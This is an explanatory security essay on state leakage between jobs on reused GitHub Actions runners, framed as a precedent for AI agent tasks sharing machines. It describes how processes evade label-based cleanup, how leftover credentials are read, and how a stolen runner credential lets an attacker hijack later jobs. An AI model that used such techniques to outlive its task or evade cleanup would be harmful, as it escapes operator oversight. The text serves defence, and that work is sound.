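# Reused CI runners as a precedent for leakage between AI agent tasks

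## How CI runners work and what reusing one means

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests software whenever someone changes its code, using a machine called a runner. Some projects reuse a runner for many jobs without resetting it in between, so files and even running programs from one job can still be there when the next one starts. This becomes a security problem if the earlier job ran a stranger's code and the later one holds the project's credentials. In 2023 and 2024, researchers disclosed attacks of this kind on several well-known open-source projects. AI agents that run commands and edit files can also share a machine or a directory with earlier tasks, which raises the question of how much of the experience with runners applies to them.

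The attacked projects used GitHub Actions, the CI service of the code-hosting site GitHub, which is free for public projects. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) reports GitHub's own figures for the service: about 23 million jobs a day in early 2024, and 71 million a day after the company rebuilt the system behind it.

### The parts of a workflow

A project on GitHub keeps its files and their history in a repository. Some of those files can describe a workflow, which GitHub defines as a configurable automated process that runs one or more jobs. An event, such as a proposed change or a scheduled time, triggers the workflow. Each job is a series of steps, and each step is either a script or a packaged piece of reusable code, which GitHub calls an "action".

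The steps of a job run one after another on the same runner and can share data. Jobs run in parallel by default, unless the workflow file makes one wait for another, but a runner handles only one job at a time. Two jobs that share a runner therefore run one after the other, and anything that passes between them on the machine must still be there when the second job starts.

Many jobs need credentials. A secret is a credential that the project stores with the CI service, such as the password for the site where it publishes its software. A job receives a secret only if the workflow references it. GitHub也 automatically creates a credential called the GITHUB_TOKEN before each job and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes or when it reaches a time limit, whichever comes first. The limit is six hours on GitHub's machines and 24 hours on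 a project's own machine, where a single job can run for up to five days.

A token can grant read or write permission, and write permission for a repository's contents is enough to change the project's code. Houwing recounts that GitHub's early defaults gave every workflow a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. GitHub made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. That summer, an older project was therefore still giving write tokens to its ordinary jobs if it had never changed the setting and its workflow files didn't restrict the token's permissions.

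### One job from trigger to finish

Suppose a stranger proposes a change to a project's code. The project tests such proposals with a job we'll call job A.

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), a paper on the permissions of GitHub Actions, describes what happens next. The proposal is an event, so the GitHub Actions service schedules job A and sends a runner an encrypted description of it, including its steps and its GITHUB_TOKEN. A program on the runner called the listener, which has been waiting for work, starts a second program, the worker, to carry out the steps. For job A, these would be to fetch the proposed code, install the libraries it depends on, and run the tests. Each shell command runs as a subprocess of the worker, meaning an ordinary program on that machine. After the last step, GitHub invalidates the token, and on a reusable runner the listener goes back to waiting.

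Job A's token can read the repository but not write to it, and the job receives no secrets. That night, the same machine runs job B, which builds and publishes the project's new release. Job B has a token with write access and any secrets needed for publishing. GitHub correctly separates the two jobs' repository permissions, but those permissions don't limit what job A can leave on the machine.

### How a stranger's code reaches the runner

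Anyone can copy a public repository (a fork), edit the copy and ask the project to merge the edits (a fork pull request). A test suite executes the code it tests, so testing a fork pull request lets a stranger run code on the runner, even if the workflow does exactly what its maintainers wrote.

The stranger can also rewrite the workflow. The security researcher adnanthekhan explains in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* that for an ordinary fork pull request, GitHub takes the workflow file from a trial merge of the proposal into the project's code. That file includes any edits the stranger made, even to the line that selects the runner, so a pull request can reach a machine that the project had only ever used for its own builds. GitHub intends this behaviour, and there is a decent reason for it, since a contributor who improves the tests needs to see them run.

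To limit the damage from such jobs, GitHub gives an ordinary workflow from a fork read-only permissions and no access to secrets, according to its *Compromised runners*. This protection is fairly strong on a machine that GitHub destroys after the job, because a hostile job can do little there except waste computing time.

Wasted computing time led to the other safeguard, the approval rule. GitHub (2021) introduced it after rising cryptocurrency prices led people to open pull requests solely to mine coins on free machines. Under the rule, a pull request from a first-time contributor ran no workflows until someone with write access to the repository had reviewed it and approved the run. The rule was the default in GitHub's documentation from later that year, and remained so in 2023.

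The default required approval only for first-time contributors, which was its weakness. Anyone who had already had a contribution merged, however small, could run workflows from a fork without approval. Adnanthekhan qualified in 2023 by correcting a one-character typo. A maintainer who accepts such a correction makes no mistake, since the edit is harmless, but merging it also allows the same account to run whatever it submits next.

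GitHub now warns on its settings page that a malicious user could get a simple typo fix accepted in order to skip approval. It also says that the approval settings exist to prevent unexpected use of computing resources on GitHub's machines, and that projects running their own machines should take further precautions whichever setting they choose. Many projects therefore rely on the approval rule for protection it was not designed to provide.

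By default, GitHub still requires approval only for first-time contributors. A project can require it for all outsiders, and the maintainer then has to read each pull request before approving it. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises paying special attention to changes in the workflow files. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a block in public repositories on a different trigger, which runs the project's own version of the workflow with access to its secrets. When GitHub (2026) restricted the fetching of fork code under that trigger in June, it said the ordinary pull request event was unchanged. Since July, GitHub has also held any run in a public repository that it flags as potentially malicious until a collaborator approves it. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve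 Them* (2026) points out that GitHub hasn't disclosed what it looks for, so it's hard to tell how often the hold would stop a hostile fork pull request.

### Machines that keep their state

GitHub-hosted runners provide a clean instance for every job, according to GitHub's *About self-hosted runners*. If job A and job B both run on them, each gets a separate virtual machine, and nothing on job A's machine is kept.

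A self-hosted runner is a machine the project supplies. GitHub's *Self-hosted runners* lists reasons to use one, including more processing power or memory for large jobs, access to software available only on a local network, and the use of machines a company already pays for. It also states that a self-hosted runner need not have a clean instance for each job, which is the property that matters here.

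By default it doesn't have one. Adnanthekhan notes that anyone who follows the steps on GitHub's page for adding a runner ends up with a non-ephemeral runner, meaning one that takes job after job on the same machine without a full reset. Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, describes the same default a year later. On such a machine a program that a job starts in the background may keep running after the job is over, and changes to files stay in place. (An ephemeral runner accepts one job and is then gone from the project's list, though the protection is complete only if its machine goes too.)

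GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that self-hosted runners "can be persistently compromised by untrusted code in a workflow". A hostile job can do harm on any runner while it runs, but it can affect later jobs only if the runner is reused. GitHub has long recommended using self-hosted runners only with private repositories. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, gives the same advice in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*.

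Projects still ignored the advice, including some run by large organisations. Adnanthekhan attributes this to people keeping default settings and to GitHub showing no prominent warning when someone attached a runner to a public repository. People had to read the documentation to find the advice, and someone whose runner already works has little reason to do that. The decision may also go unreviewed, because by default anyone with admin access to a repository can add a runner to it, as GitHub acknowledges in its guidance for enterprises.

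### Task leakage

The problems that can arise between job A and job B are examples of task leakage, in which information or authority passes from one task to another through leftover or shared state without anyone having granted it. Leftover state means processes, files, credentials or settings from one task that are still present when the next begins. A transfer that someone has granted isn't leakage. For example, projects often compile a program in one job and test it in a later one, and developers write the workflow file to pass the first job's output to the second.

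Leakage can run in two directions. In the example, a low-trust job leaves something behind that acts in a later privileged job. Job A might leave an altered copy of a build tool, which job B then uses to build the release. Job A might also leave a program running that copies job B's token. The token then goes from the privileged job to the stranger, but defenders still have to look for what job A left behind, because the leak starts there.

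In the other direction, the privileged job runs first. Job B leaves a credential in a file at night, and the next morning job A, testing another stranger's pull request, reads it. The stranger doesn't need to tamper with the runner before job B runs. The pull request's code only has to find the file. GitHub masks secrets in logs, but this is little help. According to GitHub, a runner can redact only the secrets that the current job uses, so it wouldn't mask a password that job B left behind if job A printed it.

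The order of the jobs also affects which credentials are at risk. A GITHUB_TOKEN that job B leaves on the disk is useless to a later job because it expires when job B ends, but a program that job A left running is there while that token still works. Leakage from an earlier privileged job therefore mainly exposes longer-lived credentials, such as passwords and personal access tokens, and any confidential data on the disk.

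For task leakage to do harm, three conditions have to hold together:

1. Some state survives from one task to the next.
2. The tasks differ in trust or authority.
3. The later task uses that state or exposes it.

If the project destroys the machine after job A, the first condition fails. If it keeps one machine for strangers' pull requests and another for releases, the second condition fails for this pair of jobs, though one stranger's job can still interfere with another's. The third condition is the hardest to rule out by inspection, because job B can meet it without deliberately opening a file. Building with an altered tool counts as use, and so does making job B's token accessible to a leftover program that the job's author has never heard of.

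Two borderline cases show the limits of the definition. In the first, two nightly builds use code merged by the same maintainers and have the same permissions and secrets. The earlier build leaves behind an outdated compiled file, the later one picks it up, and a test passes that should have failed. This is task leakage because nobody authorized the transfer. It's a nuisance and may be expensive, but nobody has gained information or power they lacked, because the second condition isn't met.

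Two tasks are equal here, though, only if neither has anything the other lacks. An organisation can attach a runner to many repositories at once, and the *Secure use reference* notes that GitHub may then schedule workflows from several of them onto the same runner. The release jobs of two such projects are not equal, even though both publish and both hold write tokens, because each token gives access only to its own project's repository. If one project's job leaves behind a program that takes the other's token, it gains write access to a repository that nobody authorised it to change.

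The other case is two steps of a single job. For example, one step might run a third-party action that checks which files have changed, and the next might post a comment on the pull request. Moazen and colleagues explain that GitHub grants permissions to a whole job and every step shares them, so the first step can use the job's write token even though it doesn't need write permission. This is dangerous in practice. In March 2025, attackers took over a widely used third-party action, and the credentials of the jobs that ran it ended up in the jobs' logs. An estimated 23,000 repositories were affected.

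Excess permissions within a job are not task leakage as defined here, because the project gives its authority to the whole job, and the job's steps share files and credentials by design. The problem is that the project granted the job too much, which wiping the machine between jobs would not fix. Moazen and colleagues found excess permissions in 46.3% of the 12,915 jobs they analysed, and built a modified runner that withholds the real token from individual steps. Their design assumes that each runner executes a single job, so it does not address leakage between jobs that share a runner.

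## Background processes that outlive the job that started them

Some programs that job A started may still be running after its last step finishes, often by accident. *Using Environment Variables to Find Escaped Processes* (2022) quotes the developer Ben Martin, who says that a program that crashes during a test tends to leave child processes behind, and that these clog the machine until other tests fail for no obvious reason. CI systems therefore try to end stray processes when a job is over. GitHub's runner does this too, but a process can be set up to evade its method.

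### Cleanup by label

An operating system doesn't track which CI job a process belongs to. Linux does record which process started which, so a cleanup program can start with the job's first process and follow its descendants. But when a process exits, Linux assigns its surviving children to the system's first process, and the record no longer connects them to the job. Some CI servers don't follow the descendants at all. Atlassian's *Script Builder Doesn't Kill Child Processes* explains that the company's Bamboo server tracks only a script's main process, and that an administrator has to log in and kill any others by hand.

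GitHub's runner instead labels processes with an environment variable called RUNNER_TRACKING_ID. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. By default, each program passes a copy of its variables to every program it starts, and the copy remains after the parent exits. According to Barré's *How to Keep Processes Running After a GitHub Action Job Ends*, the runner finds and terminates leftover processes that carry the variable when a job finishes.

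Jenkins, an older CI server that organisations run on their own machines, has a feature called ProcessTreeKiller that works the same way. According to Jenkins' *ProcessTreeKiller*, Jenkins sets an environment variable in the process that runs the build. Later it checks every process on the computer and kills any that have that variable.

This method is weak because the tracked process carries the label itself. A program can choose, without special permission, which variables to pass to the programs it starts, so any job can start a process that the cleanup won't recognise. According to Altair's *Clean up Processes Left Behind by Completed Jobs*, a similar feature in a scheduler for computing clusters misses processes without the label. Jenkins' documentation treats this gap as a convenience and recommends changing the label to leave a server running after a build.

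The cleanup program must also be able to read other processes' variables. The 2022 post that quotes Martin adds that macOS has blocked this since version 11, which is probably good for privacy but removes information the search needs.

### Why developers want processes to survive

Some builds have good reason to leave a program running. Jenkins' *Spawning Processes From Build* gives the example of a build that launches an application server to run the software it has just produced. If Jenkins killed every process at the end of the build, it would also kill the server that the build was meant to start.

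Developers also keep background processes running between jobs for speed. In July 2020 a developer opened issue 598 in the public repository for GitHub's runner, which Lightrun's *Disable process cleanup* reproduces. The developer's builds used Bazel, a build tool that runs as a long-lived server. According to Bazel's documentation, the server keeps information about the project in memory between builds, including which parts depend on which, so that later builds go faster. GitHub's runner killed the server after every job, and the developer wanted a way to turn the cleanup off. Other users got around the cleanup by changing the label.

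Keeping a build server running between jobs saves enough time that companies sell runners that do it. Aspect's *CI Runners* describes machines that take job after job, partly because restarting Bazel's server loses what it held in memory. Although this state is kept deliberately, it raises the same problem as state left by accident if job B inherits it from job A. Bazel uses a lock to stop two builds from changing the same working files at once, but VirtusLab's *Reusing CI Runners Safely* points out that the lock doesn't separate different users' credentials or clean up between users. EngFlow's *CI Runners for Bazel Builds* describes a way to keep most of the speed. Each runner starts from a saved copy of a machine with Bazel already running, and EngFlow makes those copies only from code that the project has reviewed and accepted.

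Jenkins' experience shows that cleanup is hard to tighten once people depend on its gaps. Glick, in *Revisit use of $JENKINS_SERVER_COOKIE and Launcher.kill*, reported that the label-based cleanup for Pipeline, Jenkins' system for describing builds as code, was dead code because other parts of Jenkins were overwriting the label. After Pipeline did begin to kill background processes, a user complained in the Jenkins issue tracker of a "serious regression", because builds that had worked now failed. The old way of changing the label had no effect in Pipeline, which now looked for a different variable. Jenkins documents how to change that variable as well.

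### Cleanup by containment

The alternative is to start the job inside a boundary and end every process inside that boundary when the job is over. The cleanup program doesn't have to recognise individual processes, so it doesn't matter whether they have changed or removed their labels.

On Linux, the simplest boundary of this kind is a control group, a set of processes that the kernel (the core of the operating system) manages as a unit. According to the Linux kernel documentation, every new process begins in the same group as the process that started it. An ordinary user who controls one part of the group hierarchy can't move processes out of that part. An administrator can end all the processes in a group with a single command, including any created while the command is running.

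Labelling a job's processes doesn't guarantee that the batch system can kill them all. osgtech's *Part I* (2011), a blog post about the batch systems that run jobs on scientific clusters, surveyed the tracking methods of the time. One method labelled each job with a group ID, a number that a process can't remove without administrator privileges. The batch system still had to find and kill the processes one by one, and a job could start new processes faster than the system found the old ones. osgtech's *Part III* (2011) recommended control groups because the system could freeze every process in the job before killing them, so none could react. HTCondor, one of those batch systems, now tracks jobs by control group on Linux by default, according to its *Procd Daemon Configuration Options*. Group IDs are still available, but an administrator has to turn them on.

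A container is a stronger boundary, because it gives the job its own view of the file system as well as its own set of processes. A virtual machine also gives the job its own operating system. The table compares how these methods handle four things that job A might leave behind, assuming that the operator discards the container or virtual machine when the job ends and that the job can't break out of it.

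| Left by job A | Search by label | Ending the control group | Discarding the container | Destroying the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A daemon (a program meant to run in the background) | Catches it if it kept the label | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| A scheduled task | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the job created it inside the container | Catches it |
| A process running as another user | Catches it only if the runner may inspect and kill it | Catches it, unless it gained administrator rights and left the group | Catches it | Catches it |
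| A second container, started through the host's Docker service | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if Docker runs inside that machine |

The first two methods miss the scheduled task because there may be no process to find when job A ends. The job has only scheduled a program to run later. The operating system's scheduler starts that program at the set time, and the program inherits its variables and control group from the scheduler. Jenkins' page on spawning processes mentions scheduled tasks as one way to keep a program running after a build on Windows.

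Whether a cleanup program can kill a process that runs as another user depends on the program's authority. The search that Martin described covered only the current user's processes, and an ordinary user normally can't kill anyone else's. A cleanup program with enough authority can, and Nikhef's *gLExec Operating System Interoperability* reports a test in which the batch system Torque could still kill all of a job's child processes after one of them had switched to a different user. Many operators run the CI runner without administrator rights for security. That is sensible, but a job with permission to act as an administrator can then start processes that the runner can't kill. Such a job can also escape a control group, because the kernel's restrictions on moving between groups apply only to ordinary users.

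A job can also leave behind a second container. Docker, the most widely used container software, has a background service that starts containers when it receives requests from other programs through a channel called the Docker socket. Some projects give their CI jobs access to the host's socket so that the jobs can build and test their own containers. If job A requests a container this way, Docker's service starts it beside job A instead of inside it, so the new container keeps running even if job A was itself in a container that is then discarded. Apache Yetus' *Robots*, the Jenkins instructions for a set of tools that test code contributions, includes a final step for projects to add that kills any container left over from the test. The step reads the container's ID from a file in the build's working directory, so this cleanup also depends on the job behaving as expected.

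A process boundary around the runner does not by itself separate the jobs it runs. On Linux, an operator can install GitHub's runner as a service under systemd, the program that manages background services on most Linux systems. According to *systemd.kill(5)*, systemd by default kills all the processes in a service's control group when the service stops, and the manual warns against settings that kill only the main process. But the service here is the runner itself, whose listener stays up between jobs, so this cleanup does not happen between job A and job B unless the operator stops the service between them.

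### What a surviving process can do during job B

A self-hosted runner normally executes all its jobs under one user account. A process left over from job A therefore has the same file access as job B, and can read the source code, the build output and any credentials that job B writes to disk. It can usually also see other programs' command lines, which sometimes contain passwords. An attacker doesn't need to know when a release will happen, because the process can keep running until a job with something worth taking starts.

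Some credentials are never written to disk, but the runner's worker program has to hold them in memory while it runs the job, and another process with enough privileges can read that memory. StepSecurity sells protection for CI runners, and its guide *Triaging Runner.Worker Memory Read* advises treating any such read as a confirmed compromise unless the process reading the memory is clearly a legitimate tool. The project should then replace every secret that the affected workflows could use.

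The surviving process can also change what job B builds. The best-known example of this technique is the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers used the company's network management product, Orion, to reach its customers in 2020. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program they placed on the company's build server. It watched the running processes for a build of Orion, and when one started, it replaced a source file with a version that contained a backdoor. Reviewing the code in the repository wouldn't have revealed the swap, because it happened on the build server. The attackers also added several safeguards to keep the builds from failing, since a failed build might have led a developer to investigate. The attack shows what a resident process can do to a build that someone else starts, although it was not a case of one CI job attacking another.

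### Detecting a changed label

A process that drops its label may leave evidence. On 27 November, the security company Elastic published the detection rule *Tampering with RUNNER_TRACKING_ID in GitHub Actions Runners* (2025). The rule raises an alert when GitHub's runner starts a process whose tracking variable has an unusual kind of value. Elastic links this tampering to the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm, which spread through JavaScript packages, and rates the alert as medium severity.

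osgtech's *Part II* (2011) introduced ProcPolice, a small program that monitored the kernel's reports of new processes and could log or kill any that detached from a batch job. Its author considered detection a stopgap until clusters had kernels recent enough to support control groups.

Detection is useful because when a label-based cleanup misses a process, the job still ends normally and the runner accepts the next one. An alert gives the operator a reason to inspect the machine and shows which job to check first. Elastic advises the operator to check whether the process outlived its job, look for scheduled tasks and other changes made during the run, and work out which credentials the job could reach.

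The rule covers only Linux and macOS. Elastic's software doesn't record environment variables by default, so the rule finds nothing until an administrator turns on recording for this variable. It can also raise false alarms, because some operators set a fixed value on purpose for debugging and a shared workflow can overwrite the variable by mistake. A developer who wants to keep a Bazel server running between jobs may at first look much like an attacker.

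More fundamentally, the rule alerts only when the label changes, and a scheduled task or a sibling container can outlast job A without changing it, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that a runner is clean. The rule also runs only every five minutes. By the time someone reads an alert, job B may have started and its token may already have been stolen.

GitHub lets operators install a script on the runner that runs before each job and can stop the job from starting. Such a script could enforce VirtusLab's recommendation not to reuse a machine that still has leaked processes. However, the script would run on a machine that job A had already used, and if job A could alter the script, its result would be unreliable. Elastic suggests checking the label in the workflow itself, which is weaker still against fork pull requests because the stranger who opens one can edit the workflow file.

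When an alert turns out to be real, Elastic recommends taking the runner out of service, replacing the exposed credentials and rebuilding the machine from a clean image. Killing the process that triggered the alert wouldn't undo the changes the process had already made to the machine's files and settings.

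## Credentials and files left on the machine

Even if the runner's cleanup works and no process from an earlier job survives, files that the job wrote may still be on the disk, and some may contain credentials. The risk depends on who can read those files, whether the credentials still work, and whether anything deletes the files before the next job starts.

### Where a job's credentials are

The table covers GitHub's runner on a reused Linux machine where every job runs directly under the runner's own user account.

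| Where the credential is | Who can read it | When it stops working | Does normal cleanup remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repository's git settings, or a file they point to | Any program under the runner's account | A GITHUB_TOKEN stops when the job ends; a personal access token or SSH key may last until someone revokes it | Yes, in a step at the end of the job |
| A temporary script with a secret written into it | Any program under the runner's account | When the service that issued the secret decides, which may be never | Yes, unless the runner's account can't delete the file |
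| The environment variables of a running program | Usually any program under the same account | As above | They go when the program exits, but a leftover program keeps its copy |
| A command line | Usually any user of the machine | As above | It goes when the program exits, but a copy in the shell's history file stays |
| A tool's saved login in the home directory | Any program under the runner's account | As above | No, unless the workflow logs out |
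| The machine's cloud identity | Usually any program on the machine | Each credential lasts for hours, but a program can request another | No, because it belongs to the machine |
| The runner's registration credential | Any program under the runner's account | When someone removes the runner from the project | No, because the runner needs it for the next job |

A runner can save a secret to disk without anyone intending it to. GitHub warns that if a workflow command refers to a secret directly, the runner puts the secret's value into a script and saves the script to disk before running it. Passing the secret as an environment variable keeps it out of the script, but every program the step starts then normally gets a copy.

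Tools that publish packages, upload containers or manage cloud services often save a login in the user's home directory so that the user doesn't have to enter it every time. On a reused runner, the login that job B used to publish the release is still there when job A later runs under the same account. Some packaged login actions log out when the job ends, but an ordinary script needs its own logout step.

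If the runner is a cloud virtual machine, its owner can give the machine permission to do certain things, such as upload files to the company's storage. Programs on the machine can then get temporary credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, without needing a credentials file. The service normally answers requests from the machine without distinguishing between jobs, so job A can get whatever access the owner intended for job B. Wiping the disk between jobs wouldn't change this, because the permissions belong to the machine.

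### What actions/checkout does with the token

In accounts of runner attacks from 2023, the job's token is in a settings file inside the repository's directory, which is where actions/checkout, GitHub's packaged action for fetching a project's code, stored it at the time. By default, the action keeps the token after fetching the code so that later steps can run git commands that need it.

The default is the same today, but according to GitHub's *Checkout v7*, the action has put the token in a separate file in the runner's temporary directory since version 6. The history of GitHub's *actions/checkout* dates the change to 3 November 2025. The repository's settings now contain only a pointer to that file, so a job that uploads its whole repository directory as build output no longer uploads the token with it.

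The new location also means that the token can be deleted even if the action's own cleanup doesn't run. The action removes the token in a step at the end of the job. If the machine crashes before that step, the token's file stays in the temporary directory. The runner empties this directory at the beginning and end of every job, according to GitHub's *Variables reference*, except for files that the runner's account doesn't have permission to delete.

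Neither change protects the token while the job is running. A program that can read the repository's settings can follow the pointer to the token, because the same account owns both files. A project can use the persist-credentials setting to tell the action not to keep the token, which a job that only builds and tests code rarely needs after the first step. Even then, the runner's worker program still holds the token in memory.

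Version 7, released in June 2026, blocks some risky uses of fork code and stores the token in the same place as version 6. GitHub scheduled the block for older supported versions too, starting in July, but lists the new token location only under version 6. A workflow that still uses version 4 may therefore have the block but write its token to the old location.

### When a leftover token is useless

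A `GITHUB_TOKEN` expires when its job ends, so old tokens left on a runner show poor cleanup but don't give access to the project. The danger is a program left behind by an earlier job that steals a later job's token before that job ends. GitHub notes that an automated attack can use a stolen token within fractions of a second, so the token may expire too late to prevent damage.

A credential can leak even if its file is deleted right after use. TeamCity, JetBrains' CI server, writes the credential for fetching code to a temporary file and deletes the file as soon as it has the code. *Continuous Intrusion* (Gu, Ying et al., 2023) points out that a program left over from an earlier job can watch the folder and read the file before it is deleted.

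A credential that stays valid after its job ends can be misused even if no program is left running on the machine. Projects use such credentials because a GITHUB_TOKEN works only for the repository that contains the workflow. A job that fetches code from another private repository needs a different credential. So does a job that runs for more than 24 hours on a self-hosted machine, for which GitHub suggests a personal access token or another method of authentication. The older kind of personal access token is especially risky because it gives access to every repository that its owner can access in their organisations.

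GitHub recommends using a GITHUB_TOKEN where possible, then a deploy key (an SSH key for a single repository), then a token from a GitHub App (an integration that a project installs with chosen permissions), and only then a personal access token. This order largely follows how much each credential can access. If a credential is left on a disk, its lifetime matters at least as much. A deploy key works until someone revokes it, while an app token expires after an hour by default, though it may give access to several repositories. On a reused runner, the app token may therefore be safer, provided that the private key used to request it doesn't stay on the machine.

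Some CI services leave tokens valid after the job ends. Of the seven services Gu and colleagues tested, only GitHub Actions and GitLab CI invalidated all three kinds of token the team timed when the job ended. Bitbucket Pipelines' token for fetching code worked for three hours. CircleCI's task token, which the runner uses to report results, was valid for five hours because a job could last that long. CircleCI's own figures showed that 80% of workflows finished within ten minutes, so a short job could leave behind a token that worked for more than four hours. CircleCI's key for fetching code still worked after two weeks.

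### What cleaning the repository directory misses

By default, actions/checkout deletes untracked files from the repository's directory and restores tracked ones before it fetches code. This gives job B a clean copy of the source code but leaves many of job A's other changes in place.

A working directory is cleaned when the next job fetches the same repository. GitHub's runner gives each repository its own directory, so if an organisation shares the runner, a job from another project starts in a different directory and doesn't clean the first. The first project's private source code can then stay on the disk, where the other project's jobs can read it, until the first project runs another job on that runner.

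Even inside the repository's directory, the cleaning doesn't reset everything. Git keeps its own data in a subdirectory, which can include settings and scripts that git runs automatically at certain points, and restoring the project's files leaves these unchanged.

Outside that directory, the action cleans up little more than the credential files it created. Saved logins, shell settings and libraries downloaded by package managers stay in the home directory. Installed tools also remain, as does anything else that job A wrote where its account had write permission. The temporary directory is the only one in GitHub's list that GitHub promises the runner will empty.

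There is a good reason not to delete all this. Downloading libraries and installing compilers takes time, and many people reuse a runner precisely so that the next job doesn't have to do it again. But if job A alters a library in the local cache, job B may build that library into the release even though its copy of the source code is perfectly clean. (GitHub also stores caches on its own servers, which even a new machine can load.)

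File permissions can also prevent cleanup. Many operators run the runner under an ordinary account, while a job inside a container may run as the administrator. Files that the container writes into the shared working directory then belong to the administrator, and the runner can't delete them. The next job for that repository often fails with a permission error when it tries to clean up, which at least shows that files were left behind.

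An operator can add a script that deletes old files after every job, with administrator rights if necessary. But the script cleans only the places listed in it, and a job can write elsewhere. Killing processes by their label has a similar weakness, since both methods work only on things the operator knew to look for.

### How seven CI services exposed their tokens

Gu and colleagues studied GitHub Actions, GitLab CI, Bitbucket Pipelines, CircleCI, TravisCI, TeamCity and Jenkins. They collected their data on public projects in November 2022, and several of the services have changed since then.

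The researchers assumed that the attacker had little authority but could run code in a CI job. The attacker might be someone who opens a pull request, or someone who collaborates on or even owns one of an organisation's many repositories. The researchers assumed that the service's central controller was secure and looked at what a job could reach on the runner. If a service reused its runners, they expected it to clear all sensitive data after each task, since the next task might belong to a different repository. They didn't consider separate processes under one account isolated enough, because such processes can exchange data and shut each other down.

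To test the services, the team built a tool called CInspector. It ran on the same machine as the CI runner, decrypted the runner's network traffic to find tokens, and recorded which programs and containers were active. The team created two private repositories and two users. One user owned both repositories, and the other could only contribute to the first.

They then ran four jobs for each combination of CI service and code-hosting site:

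1. The owner started a job for the first repository.
2. An hour later, the owner started the same job again.
3. After another hour, the less trusted user started it.
4. The owner started a job for the second repository.

CInspector attributed a token to the runner if it stayed the same in all four jobs, and to the repository if it was the same in the first two but different in the last. It also tried each token on both repositories to see what it could read or change, and again after the job to find out when it expired. It used rules about user accounts and containers to work out whether a job could have reached the token. The researchers checked for leaks from memory by hand.

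The study found that tokens leaked through command lines, environment variables, plain-text files and the memory of other processes. All seven services leaked at least one token. GitHub's self-hosted runner exposed its registration credential in all of these ways except through environment variables. The credential was in three files that a job could read.

The memory result for GitHub depends partly on the researchers' decision to give jobs on their self-hosted runner administrator rights, as jobs on GitHub's own machines have. Without those rights, the runner's memory would be harder for a job to read, but the files would still be exposed because the job and the runner use the same account.

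GitLab's runner avoided this leak by storing its registration credential in a file that only the administrator could read, so a job with ordinary rights couldn't take it.

Some tokens also gave far more access than their job needed. When the team connected TeamCity to GitHub, the credential for fetching the first repository's code could read, change and administer both repositories, and it was still valid two weeks later. A later job that found this credential on the disk would gain all of that access.

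### Taking over the runner's identity

A runner needs its own credential to connect to the CI service and request jobs. In the study, "registration token" covers both the token an operator uses to add the runner and the credential some services then issue to it. Someone who steals the lasting credential can connect a different machine under the same identity. The service then sends jobs to that machine, along with their tokens and secrets. Gu and colleagues call this task hijacking.

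GitHub Actions, TeamCity and Jenkins refused a second connection while the real runner was active. The researchers found that this didn't prevent the attack, because a hostile job had enough access to stop the real runner first. CircleCI allowed several runners to use the same credential and gave each job to whichever runner requested it first. The attack worked on five of the seven services, all except GitLab CI and TravisCI, although it worked on Bitbucket Pipelines only when jobs ran outside a container.

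Stealing the registration credential also makes the expiry of job tokens much less useful as a defence. Once job A has copied the credential, GitHub sends a live token straight to the attacker's machine when job B is due, so job A doesn't have to leave a program on the runner to wait for it. Rebuilding the real runner from a clean image wouldn't cancel the stolen credential, so after a suspected theft the operator should also remove the runner from the project and register it again.

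Gu and colleagues then estimated how many public projects were exposed to this and three related attacks by examining 1.69 million repositories that used one of the services. That figure is the sum of the totals for six services, so a project that used two of them may be counted twice. It excludes TeamCity because the team had no way to identify projects that used it.

Task hijacking affects only self-hosted runners, which were much rarer. Among the 669,070 repositories that used GitHub Actions, 9,290 (1.39%) had one. Of the 100 most-starred repositories on GitHub (stars are roughly bookmarks), 7 used a self-hosted runner, and so did repositories belonging to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Apache.

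The researchers counted all of these projects as vulnerable because they used a self-hosted runner with GitHub Actions. They didn't attack anyone else's project, so the figure of 7 doesn't show how many reused their machines or let strangers run jobs on them. The paper cites an earlier finding that 44.4% of public repositories with GitHub Actions ran a job when someone opened a pull request, so strangers could probably reach a fair number of the runners.

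The team also found 8,464 secrets in 2,472 of the 9,290 vulnerable GitHub Actions repositories, or about a quarter. The projects' workflows used these secrets, and GitHub would have sent them to a hijacked runner. For ethical reasons the researchers didn't obtain any of them, so they couldn't check whether the secrets still worked. The most common were for publishing packages and for logging in to Docker Hub, a site that distributes containers. Stealing one of these can affect many more people than the project's developers. One exposed secret was for publishing a tool with 3.5 million users.

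The real totals were probably higher, since the team couldn't see private repositories and its dataset for finding GitHub projects that used outside CI services covered only 3.3 million of at least 38 million public repositories.

GitHub confirmed the hijacking problem and recommended separate runner groups for repositories with different levels of trust. A runner group is a set of machines that an organisation makes available only to chosen repositories. The Jenkins team also said projects with different levels of trust shouldn't share runners. Gu and colleagues advised against sharing a runner between public and private repositories, and recommended reusing runners only in a controlled, trusted environment.

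Handling fork pull requests on separate runners limits the damage if a stranger's job steals its runner's credential, though it does not prevent the theft. The attacker's machine would receive only other fork pull requests, which by default come with read-only tokens and no secrets.

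## How far an injected environment variable reaches

Some files that outlast a job can set environment variables for later jobs, but GITHUB_ENV cannot. A step writes to this file to set variables for later steps, and GitHub's *About workflow commands* limits those variables to the same job. A variable that job A sets this way therefore does not by itself reach job B, even if both jobs run on the same reused runner.

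White's *GitHub Actions Runner Deep Dive* shows from the source code that the runner's listener starts a new worker for each job. The worker reads GITHUB_ENV, passes the variables to later steps, and exits when the job ends. The listener never has those variables, so job B's worker doesn't inherit them from it.

The GITHUB_ENV file doesn't carry over either. The runner creates a new one for each step, with a random name, in a temporary directory that it empties between jobs. Even if the runner couldn't delete an old file, that file should have no effect, because the runner reads only the one it created for the current step.

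According to GitHub's *Actions steps can now be run in parallel* (2026), a workflow can now start a step in the background and continue with the next one, which makes it a little less clear which steps count as "later". GitHub didn't say in that announcement when a variable set by a background step becomes available. A running program keeps the variables it started with, so presumably only steps that start after that point can receive it.

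### How one value becomes two variables

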